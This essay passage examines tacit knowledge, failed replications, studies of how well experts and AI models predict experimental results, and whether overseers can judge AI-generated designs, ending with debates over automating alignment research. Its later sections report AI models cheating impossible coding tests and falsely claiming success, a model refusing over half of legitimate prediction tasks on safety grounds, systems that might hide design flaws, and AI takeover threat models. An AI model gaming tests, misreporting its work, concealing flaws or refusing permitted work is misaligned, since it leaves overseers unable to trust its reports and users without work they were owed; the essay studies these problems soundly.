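Builders of the TEA laser could tell whether it worked, because a working laser made the wall smoke. Everyone agreed beforehand on what the laser should do, and hardly any mistake could produce the same effect. The sapphire measurements were harder to judge because nobody could see a high Q directly, but errors mostly lowered the figure. Collins contrasts this with telepathy experiments, where information can leak by ordinary means in many ways, and each leak looks like success.

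The A-Lab's measurements were closer to tests of telepathy in this respect, since the software could easily mistake a known compound's pattern for that of a new compound. Whether building something settles an argument therefore depends partly on how many kinds of failure would look like success. A pump that leaks has plainly failed, but one that passes a one-hour trial may still have the wrong grease on its seal.

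### From the test to the thing in use

People who agree that a prototype worked may still disagree about what this implies for later copies or for other conditions. Trevor Pinch, a sociologist who had worked with Collins, argued in 1993 that engineers always have to project from a test to actual use. To do so, they must judge that the two are similar enough in the ways that matter, and they cannot learn from the test itself which ways matter.

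MacKenzie had found a dispute of this kind in his earlier work on missiles. The US Air Force tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California to an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics argued that small differences in gravity along the northern route might push the missiles off course, and that crews had prepared the test missiles with unusual care. Defenders replied that they understood the Earth's gravity well enough to correct for the route. Neither side could settle the dispute by testing a missile on its wartime route, because that would have meant firing it at the Soviet Union.

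John Downer, another sociologist, wrote in 2007 about tests in which engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. They have to decide how many birds to use, how heavy the birds should be and how fast to fire them. Using a standard bird lets engineers compare engines, but it also makes the test less like hitting a real flock. In January 2009 an airliner leaving New York lost power in both engines after hitting a flock of Canada geese, which were heavier than the birds used to certify the engines.

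Collins had a similar dispute in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves with lasers. LIGO's detectors had arms four kilometres long, and the team had first built a prototype with 40-metre arms. Barish reasoned that the prototype had already reduced unwanted vibration, or noise, nearly to the level LIGO needed, and that arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity. He described this step as engineering.

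Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which strengthens the laser light by reflecting it back into the detector. It had not, although the large detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement might introduce noise that had not appeared in the prototype. Barish answered "Of course", but said it would be technical noise, which is tedious to remove but not a fundamental obstacle.

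The exchange is some evidence for the value of interactional expertise, because Collins, who could not build a detector, had found the weak point in an argument that Barish, LIGO's director, thought decisive. Collins was, however, drawing on the doubts of Bob Spero, a physicist who had worked on the prototype. But Barish was right to go ahead. LIGO reached its planned sensitivity about five years later, and an improved version made the first accepted detection in 2015. Being able to identify a risk did not mean that Collins could judge how serious it was.

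### Failed replications in psychology

When there is no clear sign of success, people can always blame a failure on the builder. A psychologist whose finding does not hold up in another laboratory can reply that the other team lacked the skill to produce it. This may be true, since tacit knowledge is real, but someone protecting a false result would say the same thing.

For *Replication After Collins* (2025), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues followed 16 Dutch-funded projects that were repeating well-known studies, mostly in psychology. They report that many of the researchers had expected to follow the original instructions step by step, but found replication harder than that. One said that the original paper was good, but that her team could not have repeated the analysis at all without talking to its authors.

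Some of the work also took personal skill. A research assistant had to learn to be "strict and cold" to put volunteers under stress, which she did by practising and copying her supervisor. The supervisor liked trainees to go through the experiment as volunteers first, so they knew how it felt. Another researcher warned her assistant that using the eye-tracking equipment took practice, and gave her three people's telephone numbers in case it went wrong.

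These researchers understood the regress, although they probably had not read Collins. One explained that when a replication fails, either the new team did something differently or the original result was due to chance. To limit the arguments, they wrote down their methods and their criteria for success in advance, and often asked the original researchers to comment. In one original study, 98% of participants had behaved as the theory predicted. The new team debated whether to require 75% or 50% for a successful replication, and chose 75% partly because they thought reviewers would find 50% too lenient.

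Agreeing in advance moved much of the argument earlier but did not end it. In a project spread over many laboratories, some missed the target the team had set. One member thought the results still strongly supported the original study and the target had been too strict. Another insisted that they had to report a failure because they had said they would. Researchers whose replications failed also seldom concluded the theory was wrong. One was still sure the effect existed, and said only that his team could not show it in the laboratory.

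The philosopher Uljana Feest thinks Collins put too much emphasis on whether an effect exists. In her view, psychologists learn more by varying an experiment to find out which of its features matter, much as Labinger argued about the laser. Several of the researchers wanted to do this, but their funder required them to stay as close to the original experiment as possible.

There is some evidence that skill affects the results of replications. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* re-examines a large project that repeated many psychology studies. The project's organisers had rated beforehand how much expertise each study would take to repeat. Among studies rated as needing at least moderate expertise, most replications found an effect close to zero, and a few found a medium or large one. The easier studies did not show this split, although the original results of the two groups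 had looked alike. We would expect this pattern if some of the replicators lacked a skill, but also if more of the difficult studies had been wrong in the first place. The paper calls its evidence preliminary.

Blaming a failure on missing skill is more believable if the person doing so says beforehand who has the skill, and if those people then succeed where others fail. Checkhov met a similar standard in Glasgow, because the group could watch him predict which changes would help. Without such a record, the excuse becomes less convincing each time someone uses it. A member of the team that studied the Dutch projects wrote on the blog of Trial and Error that no single replication is decisive, but repeated failures make a claim harder and harder to defend.

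## How well people and AI systems predict results from a written plan

Few people in the earlier cases made checkable predictions like Checkhov's in Glasgow. Since 2025, several research groups have collected such predictions by asking people or AI systems to judge a written plan. They then compare each judgement with what happened when someone carried out the plan, and count how often the judgements were right.

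### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to carry out research ideas that other experts had already scored on paper. The ideas came from the group's earlier study, in which reviewers rated ideas from a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as more novel than ideas from human experts. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, so one person could test an idea within three months.

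The group recruited 43 people with research experience. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them. Nineteen got an expert's idea and 24 got one from the model, without knowing which. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results. Their scoring form closely matched the one for the original proposals, with marks from 1 to 10. The later reviewers could judge "effectiveness" from experimental results that the first reviewers had to predict.

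| Measure | Experts' ideas: before | Experts' ideas: after | Model's ideas: before | Model's ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The experts' ideas kept almost the same average marks for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, and lost 0.63 points overall. The model's ideas lost 1.05 points for novelty, 1.76 for excitement, 1.88 for effectiveness and 1.98 overall, significantly more than the experts' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended with lower averages, but with only 43 projects that difference could easily be chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the model's ideas had looked better on paper than they were, but much weaker evidence that they were worse than the experts' ideas.

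Changes by the people carrying out the model's ideas might have spoiled them, so Si and colleagues allowed changes to the details of an experiment but not to the method it tested, and checked every proposed change. The experts' ideas needed an average of 2.9 changes and the model's needed 3.1. These included switching to a different dataset or a newer model. One plan from the model relied on a dataset that did not exist. The researchers stopped another project because the idea was so vague that the person carrying it out had to invent the method. Reviewers compared each paper with its original plan and rated the two groups almost equally faithful (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10).

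One kind of change affected only the model's ideas. Six of them called for people to judge the results, which would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers carrying them out used automatic scoring instead. This weakened the experiments, and the original reviewers had sometimes admired the plan to use human judges. But when Si and colleagues excluded those six ideas, the scores of the model's other ideas had still fallen just as far.

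The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work and scored the idea on that basis. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". The later reviewers, who could see the results, also noticed problems that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with established methods and heavy computing requirements. Some of these problems must have been visible in the plans. A reviewer doesn't need hands-on experience to ask what a new method will be compared with, so this part of the error seems to have come from inattention rather than a lack of tacit knowledge.

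The averages for the experts' ideas could stay steady even if reviewers misjudged individual ideas. If two ideas get marks of 3 and 7 on paper, and 7 and 3 after the experiments, the average is 5 both times, although reviewers had the two ideas the wrong way round. Si and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation between the ideas' early and later marks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.02 for the experts' ideas and 0.17 for the model's. For excitement about the model's ideas, it was −0.32, so proposals with higher excitement marks on paper tended to get lower ones after the experiments.

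These correlations are imprecise because each group had only about twenty ideas, and disagreement between reviewers pushes any correlation towards zero. Still, the study found no evidence that experienced researchers could tell from a proposal which methods would work.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a smaller test using 26 pairs, each containing an idea that had been carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge with only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites might really have been better, but a plan can also read well because nobody has yet had to add the awkward details that make it work.

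### When experts know that they can predict

A reviewer who is often wrong can still be useful if she knows when to trust her judgement. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experiments came from papers that appeared after 31 March 2025, so the AI models tested could not have learned the results in training. Each question described the apparatus and the measurements, and asked what the researchers had found.

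About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, with three or four options. Another 32% required a written answer, which a language model marked against an expert's list of points. The other 28% required a number, which had to fall within a range set by experts. One question was how far the output of a certain optical device would drift in 16 minutes, and any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels counted as correct. Another was which of two species of capuchin monkey would have members that were more tolerant of each other and better at opening puzzle boxes.

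Without web access, the 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. A separate group of experts, about three quarters of them with doctorates, correctly answered about 20% of the questions in their own fields. Someone who guessed on every multiple-choice question and left the others blank would have scored 10% to 13%. The experts did worst in chemistry, with 9% correct, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics.

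The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating, and about 80% of the time on those they gave the highest. The models gave similar ratings, but were right about 20% of the time regardless of the rating. The experts were much better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often their predictions were right.

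This matters more to a reviewer than the overall score. An expert's approval of a plan is good evidence that it will work if the expert also says that such results are predictable. If the expert says that nobody could tell without trying, there is good reason to build a prototype. But the experts can't have chosen the highest predictability rating often. If they were right 80% of the time when they chose it and at least 5% of the time otherwise, an overall score of 20% means that they chose it for at most a fifth of the questions. For most of these experiments, the most useful thing they could tell a reviewer was that they couldn't predict the result.

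The form of the questions may explain part of the rise from 5% to 80%. Experts may have rated multiple-choice questions as more feasible, and guessing gets at least a quarter of those right. But the ratings also reflected differences between the experiments themselves, because the models too were more accurate on the questions that the experts had rated as feasible. The experts could therefore tell which of a model's predictions to trust, even though they predicted no better than the best models.

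Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models relevant facts that experts had selected, mostly from earlier papers. This raised accuracy by only about three percentage points. Nearly every model did worse when the facts it already knew were removed from the list. So the models benefited from a reminder of what they knew, much as the agents in LabBench benefited from a one-sentence hint. Most models became less accurate when they wrote their own background notes, presumably because they could not tell which facts mattered.

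Experts in A/B testing, by contrast, could not tell when their predictions were likely to be right. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which does better. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that fifteen people who had run such tests for at least two years predicted the results of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time, about the same as chance, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 24 of the 50. They agreed with one another fairly closely, so a panel's agreement could have given false reassurance.

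These practitioners had seen many real results and should have learned something from them. Perhaps a page's appearance is too weakly related to what visitors do for anyone to learn a reliable rule. Companies that run many A/B tests have the same trouble. At Google and Bing, only 10% to 20% of the changes that experts design improve the main metric. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) found something similar in 384 expert ratings of social science research, though these were not predictions of experiments. The correlation between experts' confidence and their accuracy was 0.06, and familiarity with the subject made no detectable difference.

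The experts in *SciPredict* may have done better because the answers to some questions followed from well-established principles and others clearly didn't. If so, part of their skill was recognising when a known principle applies. An engineer checking whether a beam will bear its load can also rely on known principles. So could the reviewer of the pump when she judged the pressures, but her confidence about the pressures was not evidence about the grease.

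### Whether newer models predict better

Companies have since replaced the models tested in *SciPredict*. Three studies from October and November 2026 tested newer models, but each used a different task and scoring method, so it is unclear from them how far the earlier range of 14% to 26% has moved.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that AI models are getting better at predicting results, because it tested older and newer models on the same questions. The questions came from 1,173 small experiments in AI research, such as attempts to train a language model on better-chosen text. Each model read the plan for an experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same project and their scores, and predicted that experiment's score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. If scores usually moved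 by two points and a model was wrong by one, its error was 0.5.

Predicting that each score would equal the last one would have given an average error of 0.61. The same experiment can give different scores by chance, so the researchers ran 24 of the experiments nine times each and calculated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half the gap between these two figures. Errors had been falling by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. No people made the same predictions, so the test does not show whether models predict better than experts.

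In the main test in *TasteVal*, human and AI researchers received a problem and proposed one experiment after another, while a separate AI system did all the programming. The best human expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison was demanding for the model because 24 experts had attempted the eight problems and only the best human attempt at each counted. But the researchers could learn from every failure and try again, so the test did not measure how well they could predict results from a written plan.

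The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result could be due to chance. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment to check the result.

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) tests whether AI agents can predict the results of experiments they designed. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments at a time, 415 in all. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold in advance and stated the probability that the result would pass it. Separate AI systems then attempted every experiment, including those the agent had ranked last.

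Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the result is a pass and 0.49 if it is a failure, so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a rule that used only how often other experiments had passed, so their forecasts contained some information, though not much.

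The designers of the experiments did not forecast their results noticeably better than outsiders. Kanke gave the original paper and the short descriptions of the experiments to a fresh copy of the same model, which had not seen the designer's reasoning or searched the literature. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the designer's. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a score of 0.179, slightly better than the designers'. This is weak evidence against the value of a designer's extra knowledge, because each description had to be complete enough for someone else to run the experiment. The designers had also run nothing themselves, so they could not have learned anything from doing the work.

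Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, gave probabilities that were too high on average, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. The smaller model GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251 on its own experiments, slightly worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time. The agents' rankings of their experiments also added little. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment that AI auditors later valued most, compared with 20% for a random choice, but the experiment the agent had written down first matched the auditors' top choice about as often. All the judges in the study were language models, and Kanke had no human forecasters to compare them with.

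In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to laboratory experiments and gave the models far more help than *SciPredict* had. Each agent had up to eight hours, a powerful computer and access to the web, though not to the study it was predicting. It had to rank a set of experiments, for example 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each would yield. A perfect ranking scored 1, a random ranking 0 on average and a reversed ranking −1.

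On 100 tasks from published papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 0.478, but it refused more than half of the tasks on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra attempted all of them and averaged 0.431. The weakest model averaged 0.227. A typical attempt scored about 0.40 and put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages do not show how predictable experiments are in general, because Tu and colleagues chose many of the tasks partly for their difficulty. The models also did better than chance on 16 tasks based on unpublished experiments, which the researchers did not select for difficulty.

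GPT-6 Astra typically ran almost five times as long on its highest effort setting as on its medium one, but scored no better. Agents often calculated what they could, such as the energy of a molecule, even when it did not determine the result. They also tended to assume that if a little more of an ingredient helped, a lot more would help further. The agents' rankings agreed with one another much more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33), as the web practitioners' predictions had.

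In two of the unpublished tasks, the agents' accuracy depended heavily on which property they were asked to predict. They received lists of liquids that might serve in a battery. Every model scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking the liquids by how well they conduct electricity, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking them by the range of voltages each can withstand. An overseer who had checked only the conductivity predictions would have trusted the voltage predictions far too much.

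The agents could not reliably predict their own scores. In 63 reports that stated an expected score, they overestimated by 0.20 on average, and the correlation between expected and actual scores was only 0.13. Tu and colleagues noticed that the agents tested how much their ranking changed when they adjusted their calculation, but not whether the calculation was relevant.

Accuracy has therefore improved, though slowly on the one test with results over several years. The evidence on calibration is mixed, since the probabilities in Kanke's study were somewhat informative but the expected scores in Tu's were almost useless. Other methods may work better than asking a model how confident it is. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a language model with a method for abstaining from doubtful cases scored 0.31 on the half of the A/B tests it answered, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.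 The fifteen practitioners scored −0.03. Neither Kanke nor Tu and colleagues tested people, so nobody yet knows whether experts would still be better calibrated than the newest models.

### What a wrong forecast leaves unexplained

A forecast can be wrong because the forecaster lacked craft knowledge that someone else had, because nobody knew the relevant fact, or because chance changed the result. A score of 20% does not distinguish among these causes.

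Chance is the easiest factor to account for, and some of these studies did so. Jaffe and Sherburn measured it directly. Tu and colleagues left out published comparisons with nearly equal results, and the laboratories repeated the measurements behind the unpublished tasks. The models' failure on the voltage task is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone. The models may have lacked something an experienced battery chemist would know, or such a chemist might have done just as badly.

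None of the studies compared people who had done the work with equally well-read people who had not. The experts in *SciPredict* were specialists, and the reviewers of research ideas were nearly all active researchers. The studies show how well such people predict, but they can't show how much of that success came from practice or whether people with more practice would have avoided the same failures.

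None of the plans was for a large engineered device. Sehwag and colleagues excluded engineering, and each of Kanke's experiments had to run on one machine in under 45 minutes. Predicting the result of a published experiment is probably harder than reviewing an ordinary design, because scientists tend to publish results that were not obvious beforehand, while many new designs are modest changes to old ones. A reviewer also usually needs to know only whether a device will drift too much, not exactly how far it will drift.

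In another way, these forecasters had an easier job than a reviewer, because they were told what to predict. Someone who is asked "Will this grease make the seal swell within a month?" may well work out the answer or look it up, but nobody asked the pump's reviewer that question. A test that names the quantity to predict cannot show whether people would have thought to ask about it, and failing to ask may be the most common failure in a real review.

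A better study would give readers complete designs and have them predict only whether each would work. Suppose researchers collect 100 designs for small pumps, half faulty, and build each one five times. Eight of the faulty designs leak in some builds but not in others by chance, so no reader could predict which builds will leak. The other 42 leak in every build.

Suppose three groups judge drawings of 42 pumps, each of which turns out to have a fault when built. Engineers who have read a great deal about pumps but never worked on one reject 15 of the designs. Experienced fitters reject 27. A third group, with the same background as the engineers plus the fitters' written notes on everything they look for, rejects 22. Assume for simplicity that the fitters catch everything the other groups catch, and that the notes only add to what engineers notice. Then detecting seven of the faults depends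 on knowledge that was merely unwritten, and detecting another five depends on knowledge that the notes failed to convey, which is the best candidate for tacit knowledge in the strict sense. No group predicts the remaining 15 faults, but some other specialist might have, so a wider panel would be needed before concluding that those faults were unknown to everyone.

The researchers would have to compare how many sound designs each group rejected, not just how many faults it caught. A reviewer who rejected all 100 designs would catch every fault, and fitters might catch more faults simply because they are more suspicious. The researchers would also have to ask for probabilities as well as verdicts, to see which reviewers could tell when they were guessing.

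People who become fitters may also differ from people who become engineers in ways unrelated to practice. To rule this out, the researchers could randomly assign beginners to spend several months either in a workshop or with books and drawings, much as Hong and colleagues randomly assigned access to language models. If the workshop group then judged new drawings better, practice would be the likely reason.

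Pumps are cheap enough to build five copies of each of a hundred designs, but nobody will do that with jet engines. For large devices, researchers would probably have to rely on old forecasts, such as the weapons designers' predictions of yield. Even if these turned out to be accurate, researchers could not tell why, because the forecasters usually had the practical experience, the documents and the confidence of their colleagues all at once.

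## Whether overseers of AI designs can recognise what would fail

The weapons designers who forecast yields had worked on earlier weapons themselves. An overseer who receives a design from an AI system may have nothing to go on except the documents. The worry about this takes the form of an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system proposes a design unlike anything that engineers already build.
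2. People can learn the signs that such a design will fail only through practice.
3. The overseer lacks that practice.
4. Her approval is therefore weak evidence that the design will work.

These premises are hard to satisfy together. If nobody has built anything like the design, as with the valve that joined two new alloys, nobody has learned how it fails, and even the best engineer would have to try it out. The argument works best for a design that is new as a whole but includes parts people know well. An AI system might propose a pump with a new layout and still put a common grease on a rubber seal. An overseer who had never fitted a seal would miss the mistake that a fitter would spot in the drawing.

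The overseer can partly make up for her lack of practice by hiring a fitter, or by spending enough time among fitters to gain interactional expertise. But she has to know which trade to ask, which is harder to guess when the layout is unfamiliar. An AI system that produces a hundred designs a week would also soon exhaust any panel of experienced people.

In some fields, but not all, people can learn the signs of failure only through practice. In one branch of radio engineering, practitioners' sense of what would work turned out to be partly wrong.

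### Radio chips that engineers could measure but not interpret

Phones and car radars contain chips that send and receive radio signals. Engineers have designed them by hand, a "dark art" that takes years to master, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by the Princeton engineer Kaushik Sengupta. They usually start from a familiar template and adjust it.

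Sengupta's group stopped using the templates. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) described each structure as a grid of small squares, each in one of two states, and trained neural networks to predict how it would scatter and radiate radio waves. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a program then searched for designs by generating 4,000 grids at random, keeping those whose predicted behaviour came closest to the target, altering them at random and repeating the process. A chip 300 micrometres across took about six minutes to design, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

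The group made some of the chips, which performed about as well as the networks had predicted. Uday Khankhoje, one of the engineers, said the designs "ran counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition". Sengupta thought one amplifier looked like a QR code. "Humans cannot understand them, but they can work better," he told ZME Science.

An experienced designer who reviewed these layouts on paper might well have rejected them, much as a careful reader of the equations would have rejected the banister rail in the laser. The overseers didn't need to interpret the layouts because they could state in numbers what each chip should do. Simulations are reliable here because the physics of radio waves is well understood, and engineers can safely make a sample and measure it.

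In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) found out how such a design works. Their filter passes low frequencies and blocks high ones, and is laid out as a 13-by-13 grid of squares, each with or without metal. It behaved as the simulation had predicted. It let through at least 92% of the signal's power up to 7 gigahertz and less than 1% beyond 9.5 gigahertz.

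Those measurements compare what enters the filter with what leaves it, so they could not explain the layout. The group therefore mapped the electric field above the filter with a small moving glass probe. At frequencies the filter lets through, the field followed a continuous path of metal squares from one end to the other, as it would along an ordinary transmission line. Near the cut-off, the pattern resembled a familiar kind of filter made from neighbouring lines. Nobody had given the program these shapes to start from. Zhou and colleagues call the resemblance only partial, but engineers now understand something about the design that nobody could have explained when the program produced it.

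An overseer still has to decide what to measure. The network had learned to predict behaviour at 19 frequencies between 1 and 10 gigahertz. To find out how the filter behaves at 15 gigahertz, or after ten summers in a parked car, she has to ask for another test. The published chips are also a small selection that someone chose to make and report, so they do not show how often such designs fail.

### Proofs that a computer can check

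An overseer can accept a computer-checked proof without an explanation or a trial. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. The check works the same way whoever wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone can understand it. Proofs in ordinary prose protect less against error. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists convincing but false proofs among the errors AI models have already made, and a formal check would reject these.

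Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement says what people wanted to prove. For a physical design, the proof is also about a model of the device rather than the device itself. Suppose an AI system proves that a boiler's control program will never order two valves to be open at once. The proof is correct, but one of the valves rusts and sticks open, so both end up open. A fitter would have known about the rust. The overseer may therefore need practical knowledge to judge the proof's assumptions, even though she doesn't need it to check the steps.

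### What the AI system knows about a flaw

The overseer could also ask the AI system whether its design has a flaw. How much this helps depends on what the system has learned.

Sometimes the system lacks the relevant knowledge too. If its training data didn't cover what the grease does to the rubber, it will specify the grease and honestly report that it knows of no problem. Other systems trained on much the same text would probably give the same answer, so the overseer would need to ask a fitter or test a seal in the grease for a month.

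Sometimes an AI system has learned something it cannot state, as with the networks that predicted the radio chips' behaviour. Asking for reasons may then mislead the overseer, because a system that can write fluent explanations may give a wrong one. The inventors of the double discharge laser had a good design but a mistaken account of why it worked. An overseer who judges a design by its explanation will reject some good designs and accept some bad ones. She learns more from measurements and from how the system's earlier designs turned out.

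In other cases the system has information about a flaw but leaves it out. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which researchers gave two earlier models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. The researchers could easily catch these falsehoods because they knew the tasks were impossible, but an overseer of a real design has no such knowledge. She is in a similar position to the laser scientists' visitors, whose hosts answered questions but volunteered nothing. However, a system trying to hide a flaw might also choose one she was unlikely to find, so she would need checks that don't rely on the system's account.

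### How much an approval is worth

Approval can be weaker or stronger evidence that a design will work, depending on how often the reviewer passes good designs and bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one design in five works, and that a skilled reviewer passes 90% of good designs and 30% of bad ones. Out of 100 designs, she passes 18 of the 20 good ones (0.9 × 20) and 24 of the 80 bad ones (0.3 × 80). Of the 42 she passes, 18 will work, so her approval raises the chance that a design works from 20% to 43%.

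A second reviewer who is just as skilled, and whose mistakes are independent of hers, would pass 90% of the 18 good designs (16.2) and 30% of the 24 bad ones (7.2). Of the 23.4 designs that pass both reviews, 69% would work.

But suppose half the bad designs have a flaw like the grease, which neither reviewer can see. These 40 designs look good to both reviewers, so each passes 90% of them.

| Designs | Submitted | Passed by one reviewer | Passed by both |
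|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Bad, with a flaw they can see | 40 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Bad, with a flaw they cannot see | 40 | 36 | 32.4 |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 52.2 |
| Share that will work | 20% | 27% | 31% |

One review now raises the chance that a design works from 20% to only 27% (18 out of 66), and a second raises it to 31% (16.2 out of 52.2). More reviewers with the same gap would add very little. Even if they rejected every design with a visible flaw, the remaining designs would still include two bad ones for every good one, so the chance could never exceed 33%. Ten reviewers would almost reach that figure, but they would reject about 65% of the good designs.

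A second reviewer who had worked with seals would help much more. If he passed only 30% of bad designs of either kind, 16.2 good designs and 14.4 bad ones would pass both reviews, so 53% of the approved designs would work.

The overseer may not know that the gap exists, because people usually test reviewers on known faults. On such a test, both reviewers would reject 70% of bad designs, but each actually rejects only 40%.

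Review also changes which flaws remain. Half of the bad designs submitted had an invisible flaw, but the share rose to 75% among bad designs that passed one review and 90% among those that passed both. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to have a similar effect on what AI systems produce in the first place. If people reward a system for work that reviewers approve, it learns to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, and its remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone. It could explain why a language model's research ideas scored higher than experts' ideas on paper but lost more marks once people had tried them, though the model's training may not have been the reason.

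### The dispute over handing safety research to AI

AI safety researchers have argued about oversight for years, because many AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of the work of making later systems safe.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the main obstacle is the overseer's own ignorance. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares the overseer to a client in a comic video who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink. The client does not understand that this is impossible, so even an honest expert cannot help him. He may not find an honest expert anyway, since it takes some expertise to tell experts from confident frauds. He may also fail to notice that the work has gone wrong, in which case he cannot improve in the usual way, by seeing what failed and fixing it.

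Wentworth considers whether better tools could protect the client. Pilots of one aeroplane used to retract the landing gear by accident because its lever was identical to the one beside it, until somebody attached a small rubber wheel to it. But whoever designs such a safeguard has to know which mistake users make. Wentworth therefore advises overseers to learn the subject themselves, and expects even partial understanding to help.

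Wentworth's argument seems to prove too much, since people rely every day on surgeons, accountants and engineers whose work they could not do. They mostly get good results, but partly because they can judge whom to trust from the results of many earlier operations and buildings. A review beneath the essay objects that he does not address the main hope of people who want to outsource research, that checking an idea is easier than inventing it. If that hope were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment could not convince others any better than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer still thought that outsourcing would require small steps, long reflection on each proposal and safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

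Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more sweeping claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of arguments published by MIRI, the research institute he founded. He holds that people could not inspect the output of a very capable AI system and tell whether its consequences would be good, because those consequences depend on too much of the world that people do not understand. He also thinks that no output simple enough for people to check would be powerful enough to save them from other dangerous AI systems. His argument does not depend on tacit knowledge, because years of building things would not give people the understanding he says they lack.

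Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, shares Yudkowsky's fear that powerful AI systems could deliberately and irreversibly take control from humanity. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he rejects Yudkowsky's pessimism about checking, arguing that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it.

Much of that experience comes from fields where people check a thing by trying it. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest where an overseer can safely try the output before depending on it, and Yudkowsky's where she must already depend on it at the first real trial.

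Disagreements about AI show that checking an argument can be only slightly easier than producing one. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Clymer recalls how confused people were in 2021 about which side was right on how suddenly AI would advance. Both sides made reasonable points, and readers could not tell whose were correct. Clymer summarises the worry of Yudkowsky and Wentworth as "garbage-in, garbage-out", since overseers who do not know how to do the research might train an AI system to repeat their own mistakes.

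Carlsmith thinks overseers can recognise failures more easily in some kinds of research than in others. In the talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he is most hopeful about work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and less hopeful about "conceptual" work, which they have to judge mainly by argument. He suggests automating the experimental and formal work and using its results to help automate the conceptual work. In a discussion of his essay, he adds that much alignment research seems comparable to biology, physics or computer science, where people have a better record of evaluating work than in philosophy or futurism.

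Other fields will want to solve the same problem, so Carlsmith expects a great deal of effort to go into it. But he warns that their solutions may not be good enough for alignment, since mistakes in those fields may matter less, and may come too late if AI research speeds up before the rest of science does.

Some evidence already suggests that AI systems can do the measurable part. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that it had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, in a model without making it less capable. For deception, the agents' best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model four and a half times as large.

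Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, reply that people still have to judge what such measurements mean. Nobody can safely release a very powerful system to see whether it does harm, so researchers measure substitutes, such as its behaviour in a staged situation. Designing that situation involves many small decisions. An AI agent setting up the test might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to look at file names.

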